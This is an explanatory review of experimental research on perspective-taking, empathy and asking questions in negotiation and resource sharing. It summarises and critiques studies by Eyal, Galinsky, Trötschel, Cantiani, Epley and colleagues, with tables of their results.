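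The same thing happens when negotiators judge what is fair. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, used a bargaining task in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. The more each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, the longer the strikes lasted. Legal training does not seem to prevent this bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who gave a simulated injury case to 468 students from twelve American law schools, note that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness among both practising lawyers and law students.

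### Testing the advice to imagine the other side's view

Trying harder to see things as the other person does is a natural remedy for all these mistakes. Eyal and colleagues tested whether it makes people more accurate, and initially expected that it often would. In each of their 25 experiments, they told one group to take another person's perspective and gave a control group no such instruction.

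In the first fifteen experiments, people judged strangers from photographs or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, guessed someone's thoughts from a picture of their eyes, told genuine smiles from posed ones, or tried to spot lies. The perspective-takers reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view and generally took longer to answer, but they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). Most of the individual experiments showed no significant difference, and the perspective-takers did better in one of the three on smiles.

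Photographs of strangers give a perspective-taker little information, so the next nine experiments used people who had at least met, either couples or strangers who had just had a short conversation. They predicted each other's opinions or how much the other person would like various activities, films, jokes and works of art. The perspective-takers' average error was again slightly larger. Eyal and colleagues also counted exactly correct predictions and measured how closely predictions correlated with the real answers, and found no significant difference on either measure.

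Across all 25 experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect but too consistent to be chance. The researchers also tried telling people to think hard, trust their intuition or copy the expression they were looking at. None of these instructions significantly improved accuracy, and the instruction to trust intuition lowered it.

Perspective-taking made people less confident when they were judging strangers from pictures. It made people who had met slightly more confident, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

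### Less self-centred but no more accurate

The instruction did change how people thought. In four of the experiments, they also read a story in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room, and her sister then moves it to a red one. They estimated how likely Vicki, who did not know about the move, was to look first in the red container. The perspective-takers gave lower estimates, and the largest drop in the average was from 39 to 28 per cent.

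In this story, being less self-centred automatically makes an answer more accurate, because the researchers chose a fact that the reader knows and Vicki doesn't. Eyal and colleagues compare this to a coin with two heads. Anyone who becomes less inclined to guess tails will guess better, without necessarily having learned anything about the coin.

Research on buyers and sellers, or on political opponents, can run into the same problem. If researchers ask Republicans and Democrats only about issues they are known to disagree on, anything that makes people expect more disagreement will look like insight. A better test would include issues the two sides agree on and measure whether people can tell these from the issues that divide them. The mug experiments are open to this doubt because owners generally wanted more than buyers expected, so anything that raised the agents' offers would have brought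 them closer to the owners' prices. The agents who received a mug did make higher offers, but the experiment did not show that they could tell an owner who wanted $5 from one who wanted $8.

In several experiments, Eyal and colleagues gave some participants the opposite instruction, to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. Their predictions became much more self-centred, but not significantly less accurate. People often have a good deal in common with the person they are judging. Eyal and colleagues cite a study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own.

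### What happened when people asked

The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with twenty statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

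| What the predictor did first | Average error on a seven-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

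Asking the partner made predictions much more accurate, while imagining the partner's day made the average error significantly larger. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, partly because the researchers had picked statements on unrelated subjects, so one answer was little help in predicting another. A negotiator may learn more from each answer, since a recruiter who says the team is short of staff has also given clues about both holiday and the starting date.

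The predictors were largely unaware of how much asking had helped. All the groups greatly overestimated their accuracy, and those who had asked about everything were not significantly more confident than the rest. People who can't tell that asking has made them more accurate have little reason to start doing it.

### From spouses and photographs to bargaining

Hardly any of these people were negotiating. The closest case was a role-play with 101 business students. One student in each pair played a manager who expected promotion, and the other played a senior partner who put the manager's chances at 10 per cent. After a twenty-minute appraisal meeting, each student estimated what the other thought the chances were. Students who had not been told to take the other's perspective were wrong by an average of 21 or 22 percentage points, depending on the measure, and those who had been told to were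 wrong by 28 or 25. Neither difference was statistically significant. The result suggests that the lack of improvement is not limited to studies of photographs and marriages, although the students were discussing a performance review rather than negotiating a deal.

Perspective-taking might do more for negotiators than it did for participants in these experiments. Everyone in the experiments, including the control groups, had been asked to predict what another person thought. A negotiator who is busy with their own targets may not consider the counterpart at all, so a reminder to do so might help. Negotiators can also draw on facts about the counterpart's position, such as a deadline or a budget, which may be a better guide to priorities than facial expressions. In another study that Eyal and colleagues describe, people guessed how someone felt about a series of pictures, and they did much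 better when they saw the pictures than when they watched the person's face.

Asking, on the other hand, probably worked better in these experiments than it would in a negotiation, because a spouse has no reason to lie about London or Paris. The experiments also suggest that negotiators would have trouble telling when a counterpart was lying. In the lie detection test, half of the ten answers were false. The control group judged an average of 4.9 of the ten correctly and the perspective-takers 4.8, about as many as they would have got by guessing.

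### How seldom people ask

People ask less than they could, even when nobody has a reason to lie. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), by Damen and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people could question the person whose answers they were trying to predict. In the first, participants guessed how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money. They could message the partner in a chat window that took up half the screen, but only 12 of 46 used it to ask about the partner's feelings. Those 12 guessed no more accurately than the others, perhaps because people differ little in how they feel about receiving more or less money.

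In the second experiment, the task was closer to bargaining: participants estimated what a partner thought ten products cost. Those with a chat window could ask what the partner thought of each product but not for the price itself. Of the 66 people who were free to ask, 15 asked about every product and 25 asked about one or none. Being able to ask still reduced the average error, from 37 euros among people with no chat window to 29 euros. The researchers had told some participants the real prices and reminded them that the partner did not know these. This should have made it obvious that the partner's view might differ from theirs, but they asked no more often than anyone else.

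The third experiment used 160 pairs of friends on video calls. In half of the pairs, one friend had five minutes in which they could ask about the 21 opinions they were about to predict. On average they asked about fewer than nine, and 30 per cent asked about none. The more opinions they asked about, the more accurate their predictions were. Those who had been most confident beforehand asked about fewer opinions, though their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

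Just before the five minutes began, the researchers told half of these predictors that asking was the most effective method. Those predictors asked about an average of 10.3 statements, compared with 7.2 for the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. A separate group, told to ask about everything, made the smallest errors. The recorded conversations suggest that some people regarded asking as a kind of cheating. One said that putting all the questions to a friend would be "a little bit stupid", and others wanted to see whether they could guess. Negotiators have more to gain from the answers, so they may be less reluctant to ask, but they also have to worry about what their questions reveal.

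*Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020), also by Damen and colleagues, deals with readers who have information that another person lacks. Such readers tend to overestimate how much of it the other person will grasp, and telling them to focus on that person's perspective, before or during the task, did not reduce this tendency. Eyal and colleagues had found that such instructions reduced self-centredness somewhat with the story of the violin, so the effect of the instructions probably varies with the task. Damen and colleagues discuss the role of feedback in helping people adjust accurately to another person's view. The mug buyers did adjust, at least for mugs, when they learned the owners' real prices.

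### Arguing the other side's case and doubting one's own

In the injury case in *Creating Convergence*, the other 23 pairs of students received a short note before they negotiated. The students read that disputants often fail to think about the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and they were asked to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No note | Listed own weaknesses |
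|---|---|---|
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle. On average, plaintiffs still predicted slightly higher awards than defendants, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The warning in the note probably did not produce this result by itself. Babcock and colleagues report that in earlier work they had only told disputants about the bias, and this changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The disputants correctly expected the counterpart to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Knowing about the other side's bias did not help them because they needed to correct their own predictions.

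The same research group also tested a remedy much closer to perspective-taking, asking students to write an essay making the opponent's case as convincingly as they could. This reportedly did not significantly increase settlements. Students may be able to argue the other side well as a rhetorical exercise and still expect to win, whereas a list of weaknesses bears directly on that expectation. This explanation is a guess, because the two remedies were tested in separate experiments and nobody in *Creating Convergence* wrote such an essay.

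The evidence that the list works also comes from fewer than fifty pairs of students, and the note made it fairly clear what the researchers hoped to see. Babcock and colleagues argue that students had a reason to bargain for the best result they could get, rather than play along, because the result affected their course grades. They also point out that the lists stayed private, so writing one gave nothing away to the opponent. However, both sides wrote one. A negotiator who does this alone might settle more easily but on worse terms, because the counterpart would be as optimistic as before.

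## Experiments that instruct negotiators to take the other side's perspective

Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to take another person's perspective does not make them more accurate about what that person thinks. Yet in several experiments, negotiators who received this advice reached more deals, or more valuable ones, than negotiators who received different advice.

Researchers first studied perspective-taking in negotiation as an ability. In *The Role of Perspective-Taking Ability in Negotiating under Different Forms of Arbitration*, Neale and Bazerman (1983) had 80 pairs of students negotiate knowing that an arbitrator could set the terms if they failed to agree, either by choosing any terms (conventional arbitration) or by picking one side's last offer (final-offer arbitration). The students' perspective-taking ability affected the rate of concessions, the number of issues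 they resolved and the dollar value of the contract. But researchers can't assign an ability at random, and people who have it may also be quicker or better prepared.

In three experiments reported in *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001), whichever side made the first offer got the better price. A first offer acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of a high list price, which drew estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms or new roof and away from its small yard or old furnace. This effect weakened when the recipient focused on information that contradicted the anchor, such as the opponent's alternatives to a deal. A buyer, for example, might consider what the seller would do if the sale fell through. This is a narrow form of perspective-taking,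 focused on one fact that bears on the price. Later experiments gave negotiators much more general advice.

### A petrol station and a sailing trip

Galinsky and colleagues used an exercise in which a buyer and a seller negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer can pay is less than the least the seller can accept, so they can't reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needs money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needs managers to run the station. They can agree on a lower price plus a future job for the seller, but they have to discover this option themselves.

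In the first experiment, 35 pairs of MBA students received their roles a week in advance, and 24 pairs found a deal of this kind. A week after the negotiation, the students filled in a questionnaire about how often they try to see things from other people's point of view. Pairs with higher scores had reached a deal more often, even after the researchers controlled for gender and five broad personality traits. When the researchers looked at each role separately, only the buyer's score predicted a deal. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that the seller has to reveal some personal plans, but that the buyer has to draw them out and see their value. Since the students answered the questionnaire after negotiating, though, their success may also have affected how they described themselves.

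The second experiment used instructions, which only the buyers received. One group had to focus on their own role, a second had to imagine what the owner was feeling, and a third had to imagine what the owner was thinking. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and sample sizes.

| Buyer's instruction | Pairs who reached a deal | Seller's satisfaction with how the buyer treated them (1 to 7) |
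|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5.0 |
| Imagine the owner's feelings | 15 of 28 (54%) | 6.3 |
| Imagine the owner's thoughts | 19 of 25 (76%) | 5.7 |

Perspective-taking beat the control instruction by a statistically significant margin, but the evidence that it beat empathy is weaker. If those two instructions had worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the observed one (76 versus 54 per cent) would have arisen by chance about 9 per cent of the time (p = .089). Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. Even the difference from the control group would not have been statistically significant if three more perspective-taking buyers had failed.

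The control group's result is also oddly low. In the first experiment, where nobody received such advice, 69 per cent of pairs reached a deal. Those students had a week to prepare, while students in the second experiment read their roles on the day, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But telling buyers to focus on their own role may have made a deal less likely, because the solution in this exercise depends on the seller's plans. If so, the gap of 37 percentage points overstates what perspective-taking adds to ordinary negotiating.

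The advice to consider "what their interests and purposes are in selling the station" may also have worked partly as a hint, because buyers can solve the problem only if they find out why the seller is selling. A general reminder to see the other side's point of view might have helped less.

### Joint gain and own profit in the job negotiation

In their third experiment, Galinsky and colleagues gave similar instructions to recruiters in the eight-issue job exercise. Each of the 73 pairs had thirty minutes to negotiate and could earn a combined maximum of 13,200 points.

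| Recruiter's instruction | Joint gain | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Pairs who reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 10,961 | 5,515 | 5,446 | 3 of 26 |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 11,711 | 5,092 | 6,619 | 6 of 27 |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 12,150 | 6,220 | 5,930 | 8 of 20 |

The control pairs captured 83 per cent of the possible value, so they must have found many of the trades. Perspective-taking raised this to 92 per cent, a statistically significant improvement. The difference in joint gain between perspective-taking and empathy was not statistically significant (p = .22), and both instructions told recruiters to take the candidate's perspective, so they differed only in emphasis.

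Whether perspective-taking raised the recruiter's own profit is less certain. Perspective-taking recruiters averaged 705 points more than control recruiters, and Galinsky and colleagues report this as a significant gain. However, their analysis held the candidate's points constant. If two candidates have the same score, the recruiter with more points must belong to the pair with the larger total, so this analysis is largely another test of joint gain. A direct comparison of the recruiters' average scores provides much weaker evidence, because individual scores varied so widely that a difference of 705 points could easily have arisen by chance.

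The instruction to imagine feelings produced a more lopsided result. Compared with the control group, the candidates scored 1,173 points more and the recruiters 423 fewer, for a joint gain of 750. The recruiters' loss was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the concern that a negotiator who feels for the other side will give too much away. Galinsky and colleagues propose that the best position is to take the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for you, but none of their three experiments tested that combination.

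All of these participants were MBA students taking negotiation courses, and they may have expected an exercise to contain a hidden trade. Advice to think about the other side could help such people more than someone selling a house for the first time, because they already know what to look for.

### Selfish pairs and unsettled issues

A pair can also reach a partial impasse, agreeing on some issues and leaving others unsettled. Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues made partial impasses their main subject in their 2011 paper, *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations*. Most earlier researchers had excluded failed negotiations from their analyses or given them a substitute score.

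In the first experiment, 80 pairs of students at the University of Kiel played divorcing spouses dividing nine household items. Each item was worth a set number of points to each spouse, and neither got any points for an item the pair failed to allocate. One spouse valued the book collection at 17 points and the piano at 15, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each spouse the item they preferred therefore earned the pair 34 points, compared with 30 if the items were swapped. Leaving an item unallocated lost more points than giving it to the wrong spouse. A pair who allocated everything would score between 102 and 114 points, depending on how well they matched items to preferences, but leaving just the scooter unallocated would lose them 18.

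The researchers made some pairs selfish by offering a better chance of a €5 prize for higher individual scores, and made others cooperative by basing the chance on joint scores. They then told half of each group that research had shown that taking the other party's perspective was an effective strategy. They told the other half that the effective strategy was to concentrate on their own perspective and not be distracted by the other party's.

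Two more experiments used the same basic design with different goods. In one, 60 pairs represented seafaring nations dividing 16 islands. In the other, 88 pairs ran travel agencies competing for exclusive contracts with 24 hotels. The table shows the average points per person. For the islands, it covers only the eight that the two sides valued differently.

| Exercise | Best possible average | Selfish, own view | Selfish, other's view | Cooperative, own view | Cooperative, other's view |
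|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household items | 57 | 49 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Islands | 114 | 77 | 105 | 103 | 102 |
| Hotels | 320 | 251 | 296 | 297 | 303 |

Selfish pairs who focused on their own view left more issues unsettled than cooperative pairs and earned less. These differences disappeared when negotiators took the other side's perspective. Cooperative pairs gained almost nothing from perspective-taking, mainly because they were already settling nearly every issue.

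An instruction to consider the other side might itself reveal that a useful trade exists. The hotel experiment avoided this problem because the researchers never mentioned the counterpart's perspective. Between rounds, participants sorted coloured cards for what they believed was an unrelated study. Some used only their own sorting rules, while others also had to predict how an imaginary person with different rules would sort a card. Nobody reported noticing a connection with the negotiation, yet selfish pairs who had practised these predictions left fewer hotels unsettled.

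Trötschel and colleagues attribute the improvement to logrolling. In each round they counted how many hotels went to the agency that valued them more and how many went to the agency that valued them less. Perspective-takers and the other negotiators started out equal on the first count, but perspective-takers scored higher in later rounds. Perspective-taking had no effect on the second count, which the researchers used as a measure of simple conceding. Cooperative motivation raised it, especially early on.

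This supports the logrolling explanation, though less strongly than the statistical analysis suggests. A hotel that goes to the agency valuing it more has been settled, so more logrolling in this sense partly means fewer impasses by definition. Another way to look for better trades is to compare the points people earned per item received. Perspective-taking made no significant difference to this figure in the household and island exercises. For selfish pairs in the hotel exercise, it rose from 26.1 to 26.6 points, too small a difference to rule out chance. Most of the benefit came from settling more of the items.

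The evidence that perspective-takers understood the counterpart better is also limited. In the household experiment, participants ranked money, leisure and personal mementoes by how much they thought the other spouse cared about each. Errors could range from 0 for a perfect ranking to 4 for the worst. Perspective-takers averaged about 2.7, the same as random guessing would. The students who focused on themselves averaged about 3.1, probably because many assumed the other spouse shared their priorities, when the other spouse's were the reverse. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .15).

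Accuracy improved significantly in the other two experiments, which had four interests to rank. Random guessing would give an average error of 5. Selfish perspective-takers had an average error of 5.25 in the island exercise and 4.13 in the hotel exercise, compared with 5.89 and 5.17 for selfish negotiators who focused on their own view. Perspective-taking therefore gave these negotiators at best a slightly useful picture of the other side, and it may mainly have stopped them from projecting their own interests onto the other side.

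None of the three experiments had a neutral group. Telling people to ignore the other side may have made selfish negotiators unusually stubborn, so the results do not show how much perspective-taking helps compared with giving no advice.

### When there is nothing to trade

The island exercise also included eight islands that both sides valued equally, making them distributive issues. Selfish pairs averaged 78 points per person on these and cooperative pairs averaged 90, out of a possible 100. Perspective-taking made no significant difference. Even with a perfect understanding of the other side, a selfish negotiator would learn only that it wanted these islands just as much.

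With fifteen pairs in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Trötschel and colleagues also analysed the two sets of islands separately. Finding an effect in only one set is weaker evidence of a difference between them than testing that difference directly. But the result makes sense if perspective-taking works through logrolling, which is impossible when both sides have the same priorities.

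Haggling over a single price doesn't allow such an exchange either. Leib, Kee and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective taking does not moderate the price precision effect*, examined why buyers make counteroffers closer to a precise asking price, such as $249,800, than to a round one, such as $250,000. A precise price seems to make buyers think in smaller steps. The researchers expected that buyers who took the seller's perspective would also see a seller with a precise price as more competent, and so make counteroffers closer to that price.

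One experiment measured buyers' tendency to take the seller's perspective, and another manipulated it. In both, precise asking prices drew counteroffers closer to the asking price than round ones did, and perspective-taking did not change the size of this effect. In exploratory analyses, however, buyers who took the seller's perspective thought the seller more competent, whether the price was round or precise, and buyers who thought the seller more competent made counteroffers closer to the asking price. If that finding holds up, taking the seller's perspective can lead a buyer to pay more. This would not contradict Galinsky and Mussweiler, because considering what the seller will do without a deal directs a buyer's attention to the seller's weaknesses, while taking the seller's perspective in general may make the asking price seem reasonable.

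### Tasks that reward empathy

In the petrol station experiment, empathy did best on one measure, sellers' satisfaction with how the buyer had treated them, where it beat perspective-taking. Their satisfaction matters little if the exercise ends with the deal, but it can matter a great deal when success depends on the other person choosing to work with you.

Debra Gilin and her colleagues used a task of this kind, in which participants chose partners and only mutual choices counted. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* reports that telling participants to concentrate on empathy rather than perspective-taking made them more emotionally responsive and doubled their chances of a match.

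Gilin emphasizes that people can choose either perspective-taking or empathy, whatever their natural tendencies. But the Program on Negotiation warns that neither is easy to turn on and off, and that real negotiations often call for both at once. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that empathy may be especially useful in disputes, where people often arrive angry and want someone to listen. They did not test this, and because they used one-off exercises, they could not tell whether a satisfied seller would be easier to deal with the next time.

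### A habit that predicted success and an instruction that did not produce it

If people who habitually take others' perspectives are more successful, teaching the habit should help. Researchers at Tilburg University have studied this most thoroughly, in three-person negotiations. In *Taking the Perspective of Your Opponents to Get Favorable Coalition Outcomes*, Cantiani, Erle and Van Beest (2023) found that, in a game with 567 players, those more inclined to take others' perspectives were more likely to join a winning coalition and earned more. In *Perspective-taking predicts success in coalition formation*, Cantiani, Van Beest and colleagues contrast this approach with the strategy that economic theories recommend, approaching as few partners as possible and offering them barely more than competitors do.

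Cantiani, van Beest and Erle (2025), in *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, then tested whether instructions could produce the same success. Across two experiments, 1,446 participants played for small sums of real money. Each played a transport company with four, three or two tonnes of cargo. Companies that together put at least five tonnes on a shared lorry won an in-game bonus of €9,000, which they divided as they had agreed.

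Any two companies have enough cargo to win, so the largest gains no real power from its size. The smaller two tend to expect it to demand a bigger share, and they often form a partnership without it. The researchers therefore gave their instructions to the player with the largest company, who had the most room to improve. Some received a "performance tip" to consider the other players' perspectives, and the others received one to focus on their own. All wrote a short essay about the tip before negotiating.

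| The largest company's player | Experiment 1, own view | Experiment 1, others' view | Experiment 2, own view | Experiment 2, others' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposed a deal among all three | 28% | 48% | 36% | 48% |
| Average share requested at first | €5,176 | €4,778 | €5,126 | €4,756 |
| Joined the winning coalition | 49% | 41% | 53% | 54% |
| Average earnings | €2,192 | €1,760 | €2,377 | €2,481 |

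The tip led perspective-takers to propose more three-way deals and ask for less money in their opening offers, much as the researchers expected. The increase in three-way deals narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment. The two changes are closely connected, because a player who shares the bonus with two partners has to ask for less. In the first experiment, players in both groups who proposed a partnership with the smallest company asked for nearly the same amount, about €5,800. Average requests differed almost entirely because perspective-takers made more three-way proposals.

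Neither inclusion nor earnings improved significantly. In the first experiment, the researchers had also given the two smaller companies tips that were meant to be neutral but seem to have made them keener to team up with each other. When the researchers left those tips out of the second experiment, the smaller companies went back to behaving as they had in the earlier study, but perspective-taking still brought no benefit. The researchers also found no signs of reactive egoism, a selfish response to imagining that others will be selfish.

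One explanation is that the tip's effect faded, since it appeared to weaken in later rounds and a negotiation could last up to twenty. The game also gave perspective-takers little to discover, because the bonus was €9,000 whichever companies shared it. A player could earn more only by joining a winning coalition or taking a larger share of that fixed sum. Cantiani and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking works differently in groups than in pairs. The lack of anything to trade is at least as plausible an explanation, since Trötschel and colleagues found no benefit on their purely distributive issues even between two negotiators.

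It is also unclear why measured perspective-taking predicted success. In the earlier Tilburg study, a questionnaire about people's everyday habits did not predict how well they did, but one about their thinking during the game did. In the 2025 experiments, players answered these questions after the game, so those left out of the winning coalition may have concluded that they had not understood the others well.

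The same problem affects the 2025 paper's more striking claim that the instruction helps people who actively engage in perspective-taking and harms those who don't. Among players who reported relatively little perspective-taking, those given the perspective-taking tip earned about €950 less than those given the self-focused tip. Among players who reported a lot, the two groups earned about the same, so the tip showed no benefit there. Random assignment also doesn't make these groups comparable, because the tip itself influenced how much perspective-taking people reported. Players who reported little after being told to consider the other side may differ in many ways from those who did so after being told to focus on themselves.

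The Tilburg pilot study is a reason for caution about the smaller experiments. In its 47 groups of three, perspective-taking seemed to raise the largest company's chance of inclusion from 34 to 55 per cent. The main experiments had 482 groups, and their combined figures were 51 per cent without perspective-taking and 48 per cent with it. The petrol station comparison between perspective-taking and the control instruction used only 48 pairs. Its result may still be right, since that exercise contains a trade that the transport game lacks, but an effect that size from so few pairs needs repeating.

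There seems to be no direct replication of the petrol station or job experiments, and no meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of instructions to negotiators, although either may exist. *Seeing Their Side Versus Feeling Their Pain* (Longmire and Harrison, 2018) combined 304 independent samples, but it covers perspective-taking and empathy at work in general. The McCombs School of Business article *Working Together is Easier if You Can Distinguish Perspective-Taking From Empathy* notes that many earlier studies confused the two, which makes their results harder to combine.

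### Knowledge, attention or willingness to trade

Telling negotiators to imagine the other side's view gives them no new facts about the counterpart, but it might help them learn some by changing what they notice or ask. The timing in the hotel exercise fits this explanation. Perspective-takers' advantage developed as offers went back and forth, whereas better guesses beforehand should have led to better trades from the first round. Participants ranked the counterpart's interests only at the end, so any extra accuracy may have come from watching the offers.

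The effect does not seem to come from thinking harder in general. Trötschel and colleagues asked negotiators how much they had concentrated and how long they had spent thinking, and found no differences between the conditions. What negotiators think about may matter more. The paper describes research by Moran and Ritov in which people reached better agreements when they focused on what a particular offer was worth to the other side than when they focused on the other side's preferences. In the job exercise, a candidate would ask how many points the recruiter gains from a shorter holiday rather than whether the recruiter would like one, because the number of points is more useful for deciding what to offer.

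The evidence is mixed on whether perspective-taking also makes people more willing to give things up. In the Kiel experiments, selfish negotiators cared just as much about their own results before dividing the islands, whichever instruction they had received, and they then held out over the islands that both sides valued equally. In the transport game, perspective-takers said they cared more about avoiding harm to others and less about maximizing their own earnings. The difference may be due to how firmly each experiment set people's goals. The selfish students in Kiel were explicitly told to maximize their own points, while the transport players were freer to decide what they wanted from the game.

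An experiment could separate these explanations by recording negotiators' beliefs before they talk, the questions they ask and the concessions they make. It would also need one group given no advice and another advised only to ask the counterpart what matters most. Galinsky and colleagues included neither group, so the buyers who did best in the petrol station sale may have done so because they asked the owner why the station was for sale.

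## Experiments in which perspective-taking increased selfishness or resistance

When people had to share a limited resource, advice to consider the other side's view led them to take more for themselves, even though it also convinced them that they deserved less. In the negotiation experiments, similar advice either helped or made little difference.

### Claiming less and taking more

People dividing a resource within a group often believe they deserve more than a fair share. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) examined what happens when people think about the other group members first. Epley describes one of the experiments, which simulated the dispute over North Atlantic cod stocks.

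Participants met in groups of four, with each person representing a fishing group. They knew how many fish the stock needed to survive, how many each fishing group could catch, and what else they could fish for if the cod ran out. After discussing a fair solution for 25 minutes, each person decided on next year's catch. In some groups, members first considered how much each of the other three would think it fair to catch. They trusted each other less and behaved more selfishly than those who simply chose a number, and their stock collapsed fastest. Nobody had told the comparison groups to ignore the others, so the doubt about control instructions in the petrol station and Kiel experiments does not apply to this result.

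The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes another experiment, a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of good chocolate chips. Some people wrote down how much it would be fair for them to take. Others thought about what would be fair for the other bakers and then wrote down a fair amount for everyone. The second group thought they were entitled to fewer chips, but they took more.

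Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. Thinking about the others reminds people that the others have claims too, so they judge their own fair share to be smaller. In a competitive setting, it also leads them to expect the others to be selfish, so they take more to avoid losing out. Both effects can occur together because a fair share depends on what everyone ought to take, while the sensible amount to take depends on what the others will take.

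Suppose the cod can survive a total catch of 100 tonnes, and each of the four groups can catch up to 40. A group that expects the others to take 25 each can save the stock by taking 25 itself. If it expects them to take 35 each, or 105 in total, it expects the stock to collapse whatever it does. By taking only 25, it would give up 15 tonnes without saving the stock, so it takes 40, though it still believes 25 would have been fair.

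According to Epley, fishermen overestimate how selfish other fishermen are. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) call such expectations cynical theories about how others will behave. But people can make a cynical theory true by acting on it. If each of four groups expects the others to take 35, each takes 40, so the others take even more than each group expected.

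A review, *The Link Between Perspective-Taking And Prosociality* (2022), describes a similar process outside resource problems. Imagining another person's viewpoint sometimes leads people to think about how that person may intend to harm them.

### Rivals, partners and friends

Epley and colleagues also found that reactive egoism was weaker in cooperative contexts than in competitive ones. This fits their explanation, because people have less reason to expect selfishness from a partner than from a rival. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes experiments led by Jason Pierce in which competition made perspective-takers more willing to use unethical tactics.

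In the second transport experiment, where Cantiani and colleagues found no reactive egoism, perspective-takers also saw the game as more cooperative than self-focused players did. How competitive a situation feels may therefore depend on the advice people receive as well as on the rules.

An experiment by Drolet, Larrick and Morris (1998) supported the hypothesis that perspective-taking affects negotiators' aspirations and fairness judgements differently depending on whether they are on good or bad terms. This finding is more conditional than Trötschel and colleagues suggest when they cite the experiment as evidence that perspective-taking can overcome self-serving ideas of fairness.

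They also found that negotiators on good terms were more self-serving in both respects than those on bad terms. Disagreement about what was fair predicted how long the conflict lasted only between negotiators on good terms. Between those on bad terms, differences in aspirations mattered more. If this holds generally, changing people's ideas of fairness should speed up agreement mainly between those who already get on. Rivals may need to lower their aspirations, and the bakers' behaviour suggests that a more modest idea of fairness does not guarantee that they will.

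### People who did most of the work

Negotiators often have to divide something they produced together, and each tends to overestimate their own contribution. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman tested whether thinking about colleagues' contributions corrects this overestimate, and how doing so affects people's opinion of the group.

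In the first of four studies, 197 authors of academic articles estimated their share of the work. Those who first considered each co-author's contribution claimed an average of 123 per cent of an equal share, compared with 140 per cent for the others. Among those who had considered their co-authors, people who claimed more credit were less interested in working with the group again. Among the others, the credit they claimed was not significantly related to their interest in working together again.

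The next two studies manipulated how much people had contributed, or thought they had. In one, 101 Harvard students recalled a group project and listed either three or ten things they had done for it. Listing ten is hard, so the students who had to do it concluded that they had done less. In the other, groups of four wrote an essay together, with two members writing fifteen sentences each and two writing five each. The fourth study asked 70 people to recall a group that had been rewarded either as a whole or individually.

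The table shows how much people wanted to work with their group again, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Did more" refers to people who claimed more credit than most, felt they had done more, or had actually written more, depending on the study.

| Group | Did more, own work in mind | Did more, others' work in mind | Did less, own work in mind | Did less, others' work in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article authors | 4.64 | 4.67 | 4.90 | 5.53 |
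| Student projects | 5.36 | 4.08 | 5.23 | 5.38 |
| Joint essay | 4.21 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 4.44 |
| Recalled groups with a shared reward | 4.55 | 3.50 | 5.86 | 5.62 |

Caruso and colleagues conclude that considering others' contributions can make the people who did the most less positive about the group, but part of the effect comes from people who did less becoming more positive. Their conclusion fits the student projects and the recalled groups well. Among the article authors, though, those who claimed the most credit were equally interested in working together again whether or not they considered their co-authors' contributions, while those who claimed less became more interested. The essay groups fall in between. The pattern there was statistically significant for enjoyment but not for the wish to work together again (p = .109). Members who had written little were much happier with the division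 of labour after considering the others (5.65, up from 4.35), while those who had written a lot were only slightly less happy (3.76, down from 4.00).

The essay study again shows that less self-centred judgements are not necessarily more accurate. The true shares in a group of four must average 25 per cent. Members who thought only about their own work claimed an average of 25.6 per cent, which is almost exactly right. Those who considered everyone's work claimed an average of 21 per cent, which left about a sixth of the essay unclaimed.

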